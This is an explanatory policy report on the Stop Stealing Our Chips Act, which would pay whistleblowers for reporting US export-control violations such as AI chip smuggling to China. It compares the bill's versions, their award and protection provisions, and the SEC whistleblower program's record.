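# The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and whistleblower rewards for export-control violations

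## The enforcement problem and the bill's path through Congress

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is a bill before the US Congress that would pay people for reporting violations of American export controls. A person whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025 and modeled it on the whistleblower program of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator of US financial markets. The program would take reports of illegal exports in general, but the sponsors were mainly worried about AI chips being smuggled into China. Warner argued in his office's announcement, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), that violations of the export laws too often go "unreported and undetected". The Senate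 passed an amended text in May 2026, but the bill has not become law.

### Which chips may go to China

Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods and technology to certain countries, users or uses, or that require a government license to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, administers and enforces them for goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. It decides on license applications, investigates suspected violations and can impose fines. The Justice Department handles criminal prosecutions. BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the whistleblower bill would amend.

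The chips in question are the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, is the leading seller, and AMD is its main American rival. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but the ban does not cover everything a Chinese AI company would want to buy. As of December 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell processors may not go to China. Its H200, which is one generation older, may go there if BIS approves the particular sale, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The administration set out that policy in a January 2026 rule.

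The limits on chip exports to China have changed before. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the limits then in force, and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. These approvals may not all lead to deliveries. Faisal writes that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though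 it still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced chips sold in China.

This mixture of banned and licensed sales makes enforcement harder than a flat ban would. An H200 in a data center near Shanghai is lawful if it arrived under a license and went to the customer named in that license, but contraband if it came through a shell company in a third country. To tell which, an investigator needs the paperwork, or someone who knows that the paperwork is false.

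The controls were designed around the movement of hardware, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one over the internet in a data center in Malaysia or Singapore. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote a bill to extend the controls to such remote access, and the House has passed it. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued its own rule, which took effect immediately. As ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a forbidden destination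 or user, often through a third country. The rule matters for a reward program because a data center that hides its customers may now be breaking it, and the data center's employees would know before anyone else.

### Why violations are hard to see

Nvidia sells processors to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers. The manufacturers supply data centers and cloud providers, which may rent the machines to other customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes smuggling happens in these later stages. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said that they are not Nvidia's customers and that "knowing your end users is a real problem for the world, for us" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

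The supply chain does work the way Huang described, though he has an obvious interest in an account that places the fault with other firms. Each company knows the next buyer and has to take that buyer's word about the one after. BIS doesn't know much more, because its information about a shipment starts with the parties' declarations, which smugglers falsify. Singapore's government, for instance, has investigated Megaspeed, a local company that rents out computing power, over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia.

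The direct remedy is to inspect sites in person. BIS agents did so at Megaspeed in 2025, but they went with Singaporean law enforcement because an American agency has no police powers abroad and depends on the host government. An inspection also shows only which servers were in the racks that day, and they can be moved the next week.

Technology offers a partial substitute. Nvidia has built a system called Fleet Intelligence, which is supposed to verify the identity and location of chips beyond the company's immediate customers. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. At the hearing, Huang conceded that some customers and countries might refuse it. Location data could show that a chip had moved but not who arranged the move or forged the documents,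 and it would be of little use against a tenant who uses a chip where it is supposed to be.

Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, listed the routes in his opening statement as "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Each route depends on people who relabel the crates, sign the end-user certificate, book the freight or set up the tenant's account. The case for paying whistleblowers starts from the fact that these people already know what BIS would need months to find out.

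### How much gets through, and who is looking

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. The most cited estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It puts the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because trade statistics do not identify smuggled goods, so estimates rely on reported deals, sightings on the Chinese market and assumptions about how many deals go unreported.

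The bill's sponsors cite press reports that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each conducted transactions of more than $100 million. Together, that is at least $800 million, enough to buy about 27,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The true figure for those networks could be lower, because buyers also pay for the rest of the server and the smuggler's markup, or much higher, because $100 million is only a minimum. As a rough check, the estimate of 27,000 is toward the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range, as one would expect of a figure based only on publicly known smuggling.

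In six months, BIS approved about six times as many chips for China as smugglers brought in during all of 2024, according to the median estimate. The two figures cover different years and different goods, since smuggling is the only way for a Chinese buyer to own processors that no license covers. Still, smuggling is only one of several ways China gets American computing power, and a reward program can act only on the illegal ones.

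BIS is a small agency. It had about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 to cover licensing, rule-writing and enforcement, and Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026. One of the networks in the sponsors' statement handled deals worth more than half of the agency's 2025 budget. As of 2025, BIS stationed roughly a dozen export control officers abroad. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, including four of the five countries singled out for diversion risk in the November rule.

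More money would pay for more officers, and the fiscal 2026 increase is a step in that direction. But officers would still need to know which of many warehouses and data centers to visit. The whistleblower bill addresses that problem without a new appropriation. According to its sponsors, fines from violators would fund both the awards and the running of the program.

### The bill in Congress

Rounds and Warner introduced S. 1473 on April 10, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, where it stayed for more than a year. Representatives Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 6322, on November 28, 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 6322 by a vote of 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026.

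Four weeks later, on May 20, the Senate took S. 1473 from the Banking Committee, replaced its text with an amended version and passed it, all by unanimous consent, according to the page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. No senator objected, which is good evidence that the idea has no determined opponents there. But the Senate held no roll call and the committee never voted on the bill, so its passage is weaker evidence of how many senators would work for it. The House committee vote is more informative on that point because 43 members had to vote on the record.

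"I look forward to working with our colleagues in the House," Rounds said in a statement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House received the bill and "held it at the desk", meaning it kept the bill without sending it to a committee. The House can bring it straight to a vote or pass H.R. 6322 instead. The two texts differ, and both chambers must agree on identical wording before a bill goes to the president.

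The House does not seem to have done either. Reports from November and early December 2026 cover the chip bills before Congress in some detail, including one on remote access that the House has passed, but mention no House vote on whistleblower rewards. This doesn't prove that there was no vote, but a House vote to send the bill to the president would have been news in those weeks.

The other way forward is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century and to which members therefore like to attach measures that might not get a vote of their own. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Three export-control bills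 are on their way into it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, named them in July, when they were about to enter the Senate version:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write the ban on Blackwell-class chips into law for at least 18 months;
- the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad;
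- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment and press allies to align their own controls.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not among them. Neither the July nor the December reports mention it as a separate provision, so the defense bill probably does not contain it. On December 4 Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three bills and that Congress might release the final package within days. Only the final text can confirm whether the act is included. A provision in one chamber's version may still not become law. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress left it out of that year's defense package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

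A scandal at Nvidia changed the chip bills' prospects between July and December. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, which US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He returned to the job 11 days later. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) credits the scandal with reviving the bills. Scott backed them for the first time on the day of Huang's Senate testimony, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

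White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Mollman and Feldman that the most advanced American chips must go to American innovators and not to "Chinese shell companies", and that the administration would keep acting to protect American technology. When the Treasury secretary complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, President Trump suggested that Commerce may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. None of these statements concerns whistleblower rewards. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects Trump to sign almost anything Congress puts in the defense bill because he wants the military spending in it, which would help only the three bills inside the package.

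The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the whistleblower bill will lapse if both chambers have not passed it by then. In that case, Rounds and Warner, or Kean and Johnson, would have to reintroduce it, and neither the Senate's passage nor the 43 to 1 committee vote would carry over.

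## From a report to a payment: what the bill requires at each step

All three versions of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act make the Secretary of Commerce responsible for handling reports and paying awards, though in practice BIS would do the work. The introduced Senate bill of April 2025, the House bill of November 2025 and the Senate-passed bill of May 2026 differ mainly on these points:

| | Introduced Senate bill | House bill | Senate-passed bill |
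|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "Reasonable" time | "Reasonable" time |
| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | After 60 days, then every 180 | Every 90 days |
| Oath required for an award | No | No | Yes |
| Payment of an award | Optional | Mandatory | Optional |
| Fine needed for an award | Any | More than $1 million | Any |
| Split between joint reporters | Equal | Secretary decides | Equal |
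| Money the Fund keeps at year's end | None | $100 million, or pending awards if greater | Estimated outstanding awards |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the House bill before approving it. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that members adopted amendment 56 by voice vote, but it does not describe the contents. The closest evidence is a revised text that Representative Kean offered in June, eight weeks later, as an addition to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It gives the Commerce Department 180 days instead of 120 to set up the program, lets the Secretary consider extra factors when setting an award, adds an explicit power to write rules, preserves whistleblowers' rights under other laws, and drops one of the bill's lists of excluded people. Some or all of these changes probably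 come from amendment 56, though Kean may have made them after the committee vote.

### Who may report, and what they must know

Suppose a shipping clerk at a server distributor in Malaysia discovers that $100 million worth of servers with banned Nvidia chips went on to Shenzhen after being declared for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The clerk can be a whistleblower under all three texts, which cover individuals of any nationality who give the Secretary information on a possible violation. Two or more people may report together. A company cannot be a whistleblower, so a competitor that lost the sale could not claim an award, but one of its employees could.

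The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and people on the Treasury Department's sanctions list. The Senate-passed bill and the House bill also exclude people on two Commerce Department lists: the Denied Persons List, which names those BIS has barred from American exports, and the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special license requirements. Kean's June text drops the Entity List exclusion. Congress has an obvious reason not to pay people the government is penalizing, but some of them know the smuggling trade well. Dropping the exclusion would affect few people because the Entity List consists mostly of companies and institutions, and an engineer who works for a listed company is not personally on the list.

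None of the texts expressly excludes people who took part in the violation. If the clerk had forged the shipping documents, the Secretary might refuse an award under a separate rule against paying for information obtained through a crime, but it is unclear whether that rule covers someone who learned of a scheme by joining it. Participants often have the best evidence, but paying them means that someone could profit first from the smuggling and then from reporting it. The extra factors in the June text would let the Secretary reduce a participant's award, though not below the 10 percent minimum. An award would not protect anyone from prosecution.

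The clerk's report must contain original information. The information must come from the clerk's own knowledge or analysis, the Secretary must not have it from another source, and the clerk must volunteer it before any official asks. It cannot rest solely on allegations in news coverage, hearings or government reports, unless the clerk was the source of those allegations. Because analysis counts, a researcher who detects a diversion by comparing trade records with photographs of a data center could qualify without having worked for any of the companies involved.

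The House bill preserves eligibility for people who first report to someone other than BIS. If the clerk told the FBI and the FBI told BIS, the Secretary would already know of the violation when the clerk filed a report. The House bill keeps the clerk eligible as the original source, while the Senate bill has no such exception. The Senate bill encourages people to go directly to BIS, but a clerk in Malaysia may not know which American agency enforces export controls.

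### Compliance staff and the 120-day wait

Some of the people most likely to notice a violation are employed to look for one. The bill bars awards for information that a person obtained in any of these roles:

- an officer, director, trustee or partner of an entity that handles the violator's internal processes for legal violations;
- an employee of an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits for the violator;
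- an employee of a public accounting firm working on certain engagements that federal law requires.

Companies rely on these people to find problems and correct them. A compliance officer who could earn millions by reporting a large violation would have a reason to let a small violation grow. But if a company hides its smuggling well, its compliance staff may be the only honest employees who have seen the documents.

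The wording is also ambiguous. Many large companies conduct their own internal audits, so "an employee of an entity that conducts" them could, read literally, cover all their employees, including shipping clerks. Congress presumably means the audit staff. BIS could say so in a rule, and Kean's June text expressly authorizes it to write one.

These insiders can still receive an award if they reasonably believed that reporting was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm, or that the company was obstructing an investigation. They can also receive one if at least 120 days have passed since they gave the information to their supervisor or to the company's audit committee, chief legal officer or chief compliance officer.

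The exception for financial harm fits export controls poorly because smuggling chips to China may harm national security while making the company money. A compliance officer without evidence of obstruction would therefore usually have to rely on the 120-day rule. If they told the chief legal officer on March 1, the period would end on June 29. The wait is meant to give the company time to correct the problem, but the company could also use it to move the servers. Another employee could also report first, and the officer's information might then no longer be original. The bill does not specify whether the 120 days must pass before the report to BIS or only before the award.

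The ban on paying for information obtained through a crime applies only to American federal and state crimes. A person in China who broke Chinese secrecy law to get the evidence could still receive an award, subject to the same exceptions as everyone else.

### Filing the report

The Commerce Department would have 120 days after enactment to provide a secure online portal for reports. The introduced Senate bill required a new portal, but both later texts allow the department to update an existing one, which should be quicker and cheaper. Both later texts also let the portal take reports about goods "about to be" exported illegally. This allows BIS to stop a shipment, and the reporter could still earn an award because attempts and conspiracies count as violations.

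The clerk may instead report anonymously, with or without a lawyer, although the Secretary may require a name before paying an award. Unlike the other two texts, the Senate-passed bill lets the Secretary pay only for information submitted under penalty of perjury. This might deter people from inventing accusations against a rival or a former boss, but lying to a federal agency is already a crime, and American prosecutors would struggle to reach a liar overseas. An honest person who is unsure of some details might also hesitate to swear to them.

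The oath is hard to combine with anonymity. A lawyer could hold a signed declaration until the client was ready to be identified, but the bill does not provide for this. If a clerk first sends an unsworn tip, it might not qualify for an award, and a sworn copy sent later might not count as original because BIS would already have the information.

### The review and the investigation

All three texts give the Secretary 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. The Secretary must then open a formal investigation into every credible report, which is a demanding requirement for an agency as small as BIS. As a partial safeguard, the Secretary may ban people who have filed multiple non-credible reports, but BIS would struggle to enforce such a ban against anonymous reporters.

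The Senate bill as introduced gave the Secretary 180 days to finish an investigation unless it was "particularly complex". Both later texts require only that the Secretary act urgently and finish in a reasonable amount of time. A fixed limit would have given whistleblowers a date to plan around and made delays visible. But a diversion case can involve shell companies in several countries and foreign governments that answer slowly, so BIS could have called most serious cases complex. In the remaining cases, the deadline might have pushed investigators to close a file before they had traced the money.

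Over a two-year investigation, the clerk would receive 24 updates under the introduced Senate bill, 8 under the Senate-passed bill and 4 under the House bill. Fewer updates give investigators more time to investigate and create fewer chances for a leak, but they leave a person who has risked a job waiting up to six months for news. Every version lets the Secretary leave out information that could compromise the investigation, so an update may contain little. The Senate-passed bill also lets the Secretary decline to confirm that an investigation exists.

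### The fine and the award

If BIS proves the $100 million sale illegal, it can fine the seller up to $200 million. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits a civil fine to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed amount was originally $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $374,000 by 2025. At the April meeting where it approved the whistleblower bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill, H.R. 5853, that would raise the maximum civil penalties, and higher fines would mean higher awards.

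All three texts use the same formula:

award = share × collected fine

The share is between 10 and 30 percent. If the distributor pays the full $200 million, the award is $20 million to $60 million. If BIS can collect only $2 million because the distributor has hidden its assets or gone out of business, the award is $200,000 to $600,000, even though the clerk would have taken the same risks and supplied the same evidence.

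The Secretary sets the share by considering the information's accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness. None of the texts gives a percentage for any factor, so the clerk cannot predict the share. In the full-payment case, each percentage point is worth $2 million.

Two people who report jointly would divide a single award. If the clerk filed with a colleague who supplied bank records, and the Secretary chose 20 percent of the full $200 million, they would share $40 million. Under either Senate text, each would receive $20 million. Under the House bill, the Secretary could give the clerk $30 million and the colleague $10 million, or divide the award any other way. If only $2 million were collected, they would share $400,000, or $200,000 each under the Senate rule. Equal shares are predictable and prevent disputes over the split, but they discourage a main witness from filing with someone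 who can add only a little. The House rule rewards each person's contribution and covers people who report the same case separately.

The Senate-passed bill says the Secretary "may" pay an eligible whistleblower, while the House bill says "shall", which makes payment mandatory. Under the Senate bill, the Secretary could pay nothing, but any award must be at least 10 percent of the collected fine. This discretion would help the Secretary turn away someone who had organized the smuggling, but it adds the risk that an honest whistleblower loses a career and receives nothing. Whistleblower Network News argues in *House Committee Approves Bipartisan AML Whistleblower Reform Bill* that the lack of a mandatory minimum award and of funding weakened the Treasury's reward program for reports of money laundering. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, but its point applies directly to the Senate's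 "may". None of the three texts provides an appeal against the Secretary's decision, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under it from the usual court review of agency decisions.

Under the House bill, a whistleblower has a right to an award only when the fine exceeds $1 million, which saves BIS from calculating awards in minor cases. The threshold applies to the fine imposed, not the amount collected, so the clerk would still qualify if the distributor paid just $2 million of a $200 million fine. But if a company settled for $950,000 and paid in full, the whistleblower would have no right to an award, whereas the Senate-passed bill would allow between $95,000 and $285,000. At the maximum fine, a sale of just over $500,000, or about 17 chips at $30,000 each, would cross the threshold. The threshold could matter when a case settles for less than the maximum, and a whistleblower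 cannot know in advance how a case will settle.

The House bill also covers "related actions", meaning cases that other government bodies bring using the same information. Without this provision, the clerk could help the Justice Department win a fraud case over the same servers and earn nothing. But awards for related actions are optional, and the percentage formula refers only to fines under the export-control law.

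The House text expressly covers violations committed before the bill becomes law, as long as they are reported afterward. The Senate texts do not mention older violations. Their general wording could cover them, but a whistleblower would have to rely on BIS reading it that way. Rewards for reporting past smuggling could expose networks that still operate. H.R. 8202, which the committee approved at the same meeting, would make the House provision more valuable by setting a ten-year time limit for bringing export-control cases.

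### Protection from retaliation and exposure

An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass a whistleblower for lawfully reporting a violation or assisting an investigation. People who knowingly report false information get no protection. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue in federal court within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. If the employee wins, the court must order reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and payment of legal costs.

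The Senate and House bills differ in their protection of employees who complain only to their own company. The Senate-passed bill lists reports to an employer among the protected acts, but it protects only a "whistleblower", defined as someone who has given information to the Secretary. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court interpreted a similar definition in securities law to exclude employees who had reported only internally. A compliance officer who raises a problem with the chief legal officer and waits the required 120 days could therefore lose their job before the protection begins. The House bill covers internal reports even if the employee never contacts the Commerce Department.

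The House bill also forbids employers to use confidentiality agreements or other means to impede anyone from contacting the department. This would help employees who fear a lawsuit more than dismissal. Enforcement is weak, though, because the right to sue covers discharge and other discrimination, and the bill sets no separate penalty for a company that merely discourages its staff from reporting.

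Commerce Department employees may not disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. But the government may have to identify the whistleblower to the accused company once a public case begins, and prosecutors may share the evidence with a grand jury, witnesses or defendants.

The Secretary may also share the information with other American agencies, which must keep it confidential, and with foreign police, who only have to give whatever assurances the Secretary considers appropriate. In the clerk's case, BIS would probably need Malaysian help to find the servers, and the clerk would have to trust people BIS does not control. The Senate-passed bill also permits sharing with self-regulatory organizations, such as the industry bodies that police stockbrokers. These organizations have little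 to do with chip exports, and the House bill leaves them out.

### What goes into the Fund

Awards would come from the Export Compliance Accountability Fund, a new Treasury account. When the Secretary brings a case that results from or depends on a whistleblower's original information, the whole collected fine would go into the Fund. In the full-payment example, $200 million would go in and a 20 percent award would take out $40 million. The Secretary could spend the remaining $160 million on running the program and, once all outstanding awards were paid, on export enforcement more generally.

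At the end of the fiscal year, unspent money goes to the Treasury's general account. The introduced Senate bill made no exception for awards still under consideration, so a fine collected in September could have gone to the Treasury before the Secretary approved an award in November. The Senate-passed bill holds back the estimated cost of outstanding awards. The House bill keeps $100 million, adjusted for inflation, or the amount needed for pending awards if that is greater. That permanent reserve would make the promise of payment more believable, but it would also give BIS access to a large sum without a new vote in Congress, which some lawmakers may see as a drawback.

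The Fund would start empty. The Senate-passed bill requires BIS to cover the program's costs from its existing budget until the first fines arrive. The House bill assigns only the publicity costs to that budget and does not identify a source for the other startup costs.

Most federal criminal fines already go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services and compensation for victims. A separate fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism receives money from certain cases involving countries such as Iran, but China is not on the US list of state sponsors. The House bill provides that nothing in it may reduce the money owed to either fund.

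The Senate-passed bill has two clauses on the overlap, and they work in opposite directions. One keeps money due to the victims' funds out of the new Fund. The other, left over from the introduced bill, amends the crime victims' law to keep fines due to the new Fund out of the Crime Victims Fund. If the same criminal fine were due to both, the first clause would keep it out of the new Fund and the second would keep it out of the Crime Victims Fund. This conflict may rarely arise, because the new Fund receives fines only from cases that the Secretary brings, and the Justice Department brings criminal cases. But that limit also means that a whistleblower could qualify for a share of a criminal fine under the export-control law even though none of that fine had entered the Fund. The award would then have to come from fines in other cases.

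The bill ties awards less firmly to forfeiture, the government's seizure and keeping of property tied to a violation, than to fines. The Senate-passed bill names both in the program's purpose, but its clauses on eligibility, award amounts and deposits mention only fines. The House bill includes forfeiture if it produces "net proceeds" for the Fund, but its deposit clause also allows only fines into the Fund. If the clerk reported early enough for agents to seize all $100 million worth of servers, and the distributor then dissolved without paying a fine, the clerk would receive nothing even though the chips never reached China.

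## The case for rewards and the evidence from existing programs

### Why pay people to report

*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) makes the main argument for the bill. Erich Grunewald works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and co-wrote the most cited estimate of chip smuggling.

The argument begins with insiders at server makers, distributors, resellers and data centers, who often know where a chip ends up when BIS and the exporter do not. Grunewald gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that reportedly made enough components for more than a million AI processors for Huawei, a Chinese company under American export restrictions. The violation was discovered only when TechInsights, a research firm, examined a Huawei chip and concluded that TSMC had apparently made it. TSMC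 then reported it to the US government, but millions of chips had already shipped. An employee who understood the order could have reported it much earlier.

Insiders can also help prove what a company knew. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and Grunewald writes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil fines without evidence that a company knew what it was doing. Shipping records may show that servers went to Shenzhen, but proving that the seller knew their destination usually requires an internal email or a witness.

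Reporting is costly for the person who does it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. A reward is meant to offset that risk. For someone who cares only about money, reporting makes sense when

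chance of an award × share × collected fine > cost of reporting

Suppose the Malaysian clerk expects to lose $1 million in future earnings. At a 20 percent share, the $40 million award from a fully paid fine makes reporting worthwhile if the chance of success is better than 1 in 40. The $400,000 award from a mostly unpaid fine wouldn't cover the loss even if success were certain. Many people report out of conscience or anger and would do so for less. But the bill offers a percentage instead of a flat bounty so that the largest violations, which matter most to the government, also carry the largest awards. Grunewald estimates that an insider at TSMC could have earned more than $150 million, assuming the maximum share and a fine of half the $1 billion that the company reportedly faced.

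Finally, Grunewald expects the program to pay for itself by bringing in fines that BIS would otherwise never have imposed. Awards alone can't make the program lose money, because they cannot exceed 30 percent of what the government collects. Running costs could, if BIS hired people to read thousands of tips and few led to a fine. Grunewald still wants BIS to hire them, because insiders are unlikely to risk their careers for a reward that may take a decade to arrive.

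### Who supports the bill

The House bill's cosponsors include the two leaders of the House Select Committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi. In *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., 2025), Moolenaar stressed protecting witnesses from retaliation, and Krishnamoorthi said that a strong program would "surface the facts we too often miss". Both regard computing power as central to the rivalry with China, so they see the bill primarily as a national security measure.

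FDD Action, an advocacy organization that favors a hard line on China, predicted in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the program would "dramatically expand" BIS's ability to detect smuggling networks. It offered no evidence for the size of the effect, and it endorsed 14 other export-control bills in the same document. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies on AI policy, also endorsed the bill. The IAPS *Issue Brief* repeats Grunewald's view that the program would probably pay for itself, but it adds little independent support because Grunewald works at IAPS.

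*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026) argues that rewards have worked in other fields and would work for export controls. It comes from a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Such lawyers have a financial interest in rewards because they commonly take a share of the award as their fee. At one third, a $40 million award would bring the lawyer about $13 million. These lawyers also know better than most how the existing programs treat whistleblowers, and much of the criticism of those programs comes from them.

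### How the securities program works

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. If a person gives the SEC original information about a securities violation and the resulting case produces penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a public notice and the whistleblower can apply for an award. SEC staff make a preliminary recommendation, the applicant can contest it, and the commissioners decide. The award must be 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. An applicant who receives nothing can appeal to a federal court, which the export-control bill would not allow.

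The SEC has detailed rules for choosing the percentage. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it normally pays the full 30 percent if the whistleblower did nothing wrong and it expects the maximum award to be no more than $5 million, which corresponds to about $16.7 million collected. In larger cases, it pays more to people who supply significant information, help investigators or report internally first, and less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited too long. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the wrongdoing. BIS could adopt similar rules to reduce the uncertainty about how the Secretary would set awards.

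The Merrill Lynch case shows the program at its most effective. The brokerage, part of Bank of America, used accounting tricks to fund its own trading with billions of dollars from a reserve that protected its customers. If Merrill had failed, the reserve would not have covered what it owed them. Insiders told the SEC, and in 2016 Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. In 2018 the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, or 20 percent of that amount. Merrill could pay, it was under American jurisdiction, and its employees understood the scheme.

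The amounts vary greatly from year to year. The figures below come from the SEC's report for 2025, its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and, for 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year (ends September 30) | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
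| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes a single award of more than $50 million, which made up about a third of the 2026 total. The other 64 awards averaged less than $1.7 million. The program has awarded more than $2.4 billion since it began.

Most people who send a tip never receive an award. The SEC took in about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, although two people sent about 12,000 of them. It rejected the claims of 275 people that year, almost six for every award it made. The rejections may reflect weak claims. Some applicants had given investigators no information, and others had sent tips that the staff did not use. But whistleblowers' lawyers suspect that the SEC has become less generous. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower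 Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025.

The wait for an award is hard to measure because the SEC's 2025 report gives no average. In the Merrill case, the award came two years after the settlement, and the whistleblower also had to wait through the investigation. Payments also lag behind decisions. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million but granted only $60 million in new awards, so most of the money went to awards granted in earlier years.

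Supporters often cite the penalties that whistleblowers helped to bring about. Grunewald estimates these at $7 billion to $22 billion, based on the $2.2 billion that the SEC had awarded by 2024 and the maximum and minimum shares of penalties that whistleblowers can receive. IAPS puts the figure at more than $6 billion over a decade. Neither number measures what the program added, because the SEC also rewards people who help with investigations already under way, and it would have won some of those cases anyway.

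Awards also depend on how vigorously the agency enforces the law. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with a record $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024. More than half of the 2024 figure was a judgment against Terraform Labs, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company, and its founder, and the SEC never expected to collect most of that judgment. Fewer or smaller cases now will mean smaller awards in a few years, even if the tips are good. Awards under a BIS program would also depend on the agency's enforcement, and BIS has a much shorter record of large fines.

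### Do rewards reduce wrongdoing?

A reward can bring more violations to light, and it can discourage people from committing them because they fear being reported.

The evidence that rewards help detect fraud is fairly good. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Health care employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, because their companies receive large sums of government money. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large and consistent with rewards encouraging employees to report fraud.

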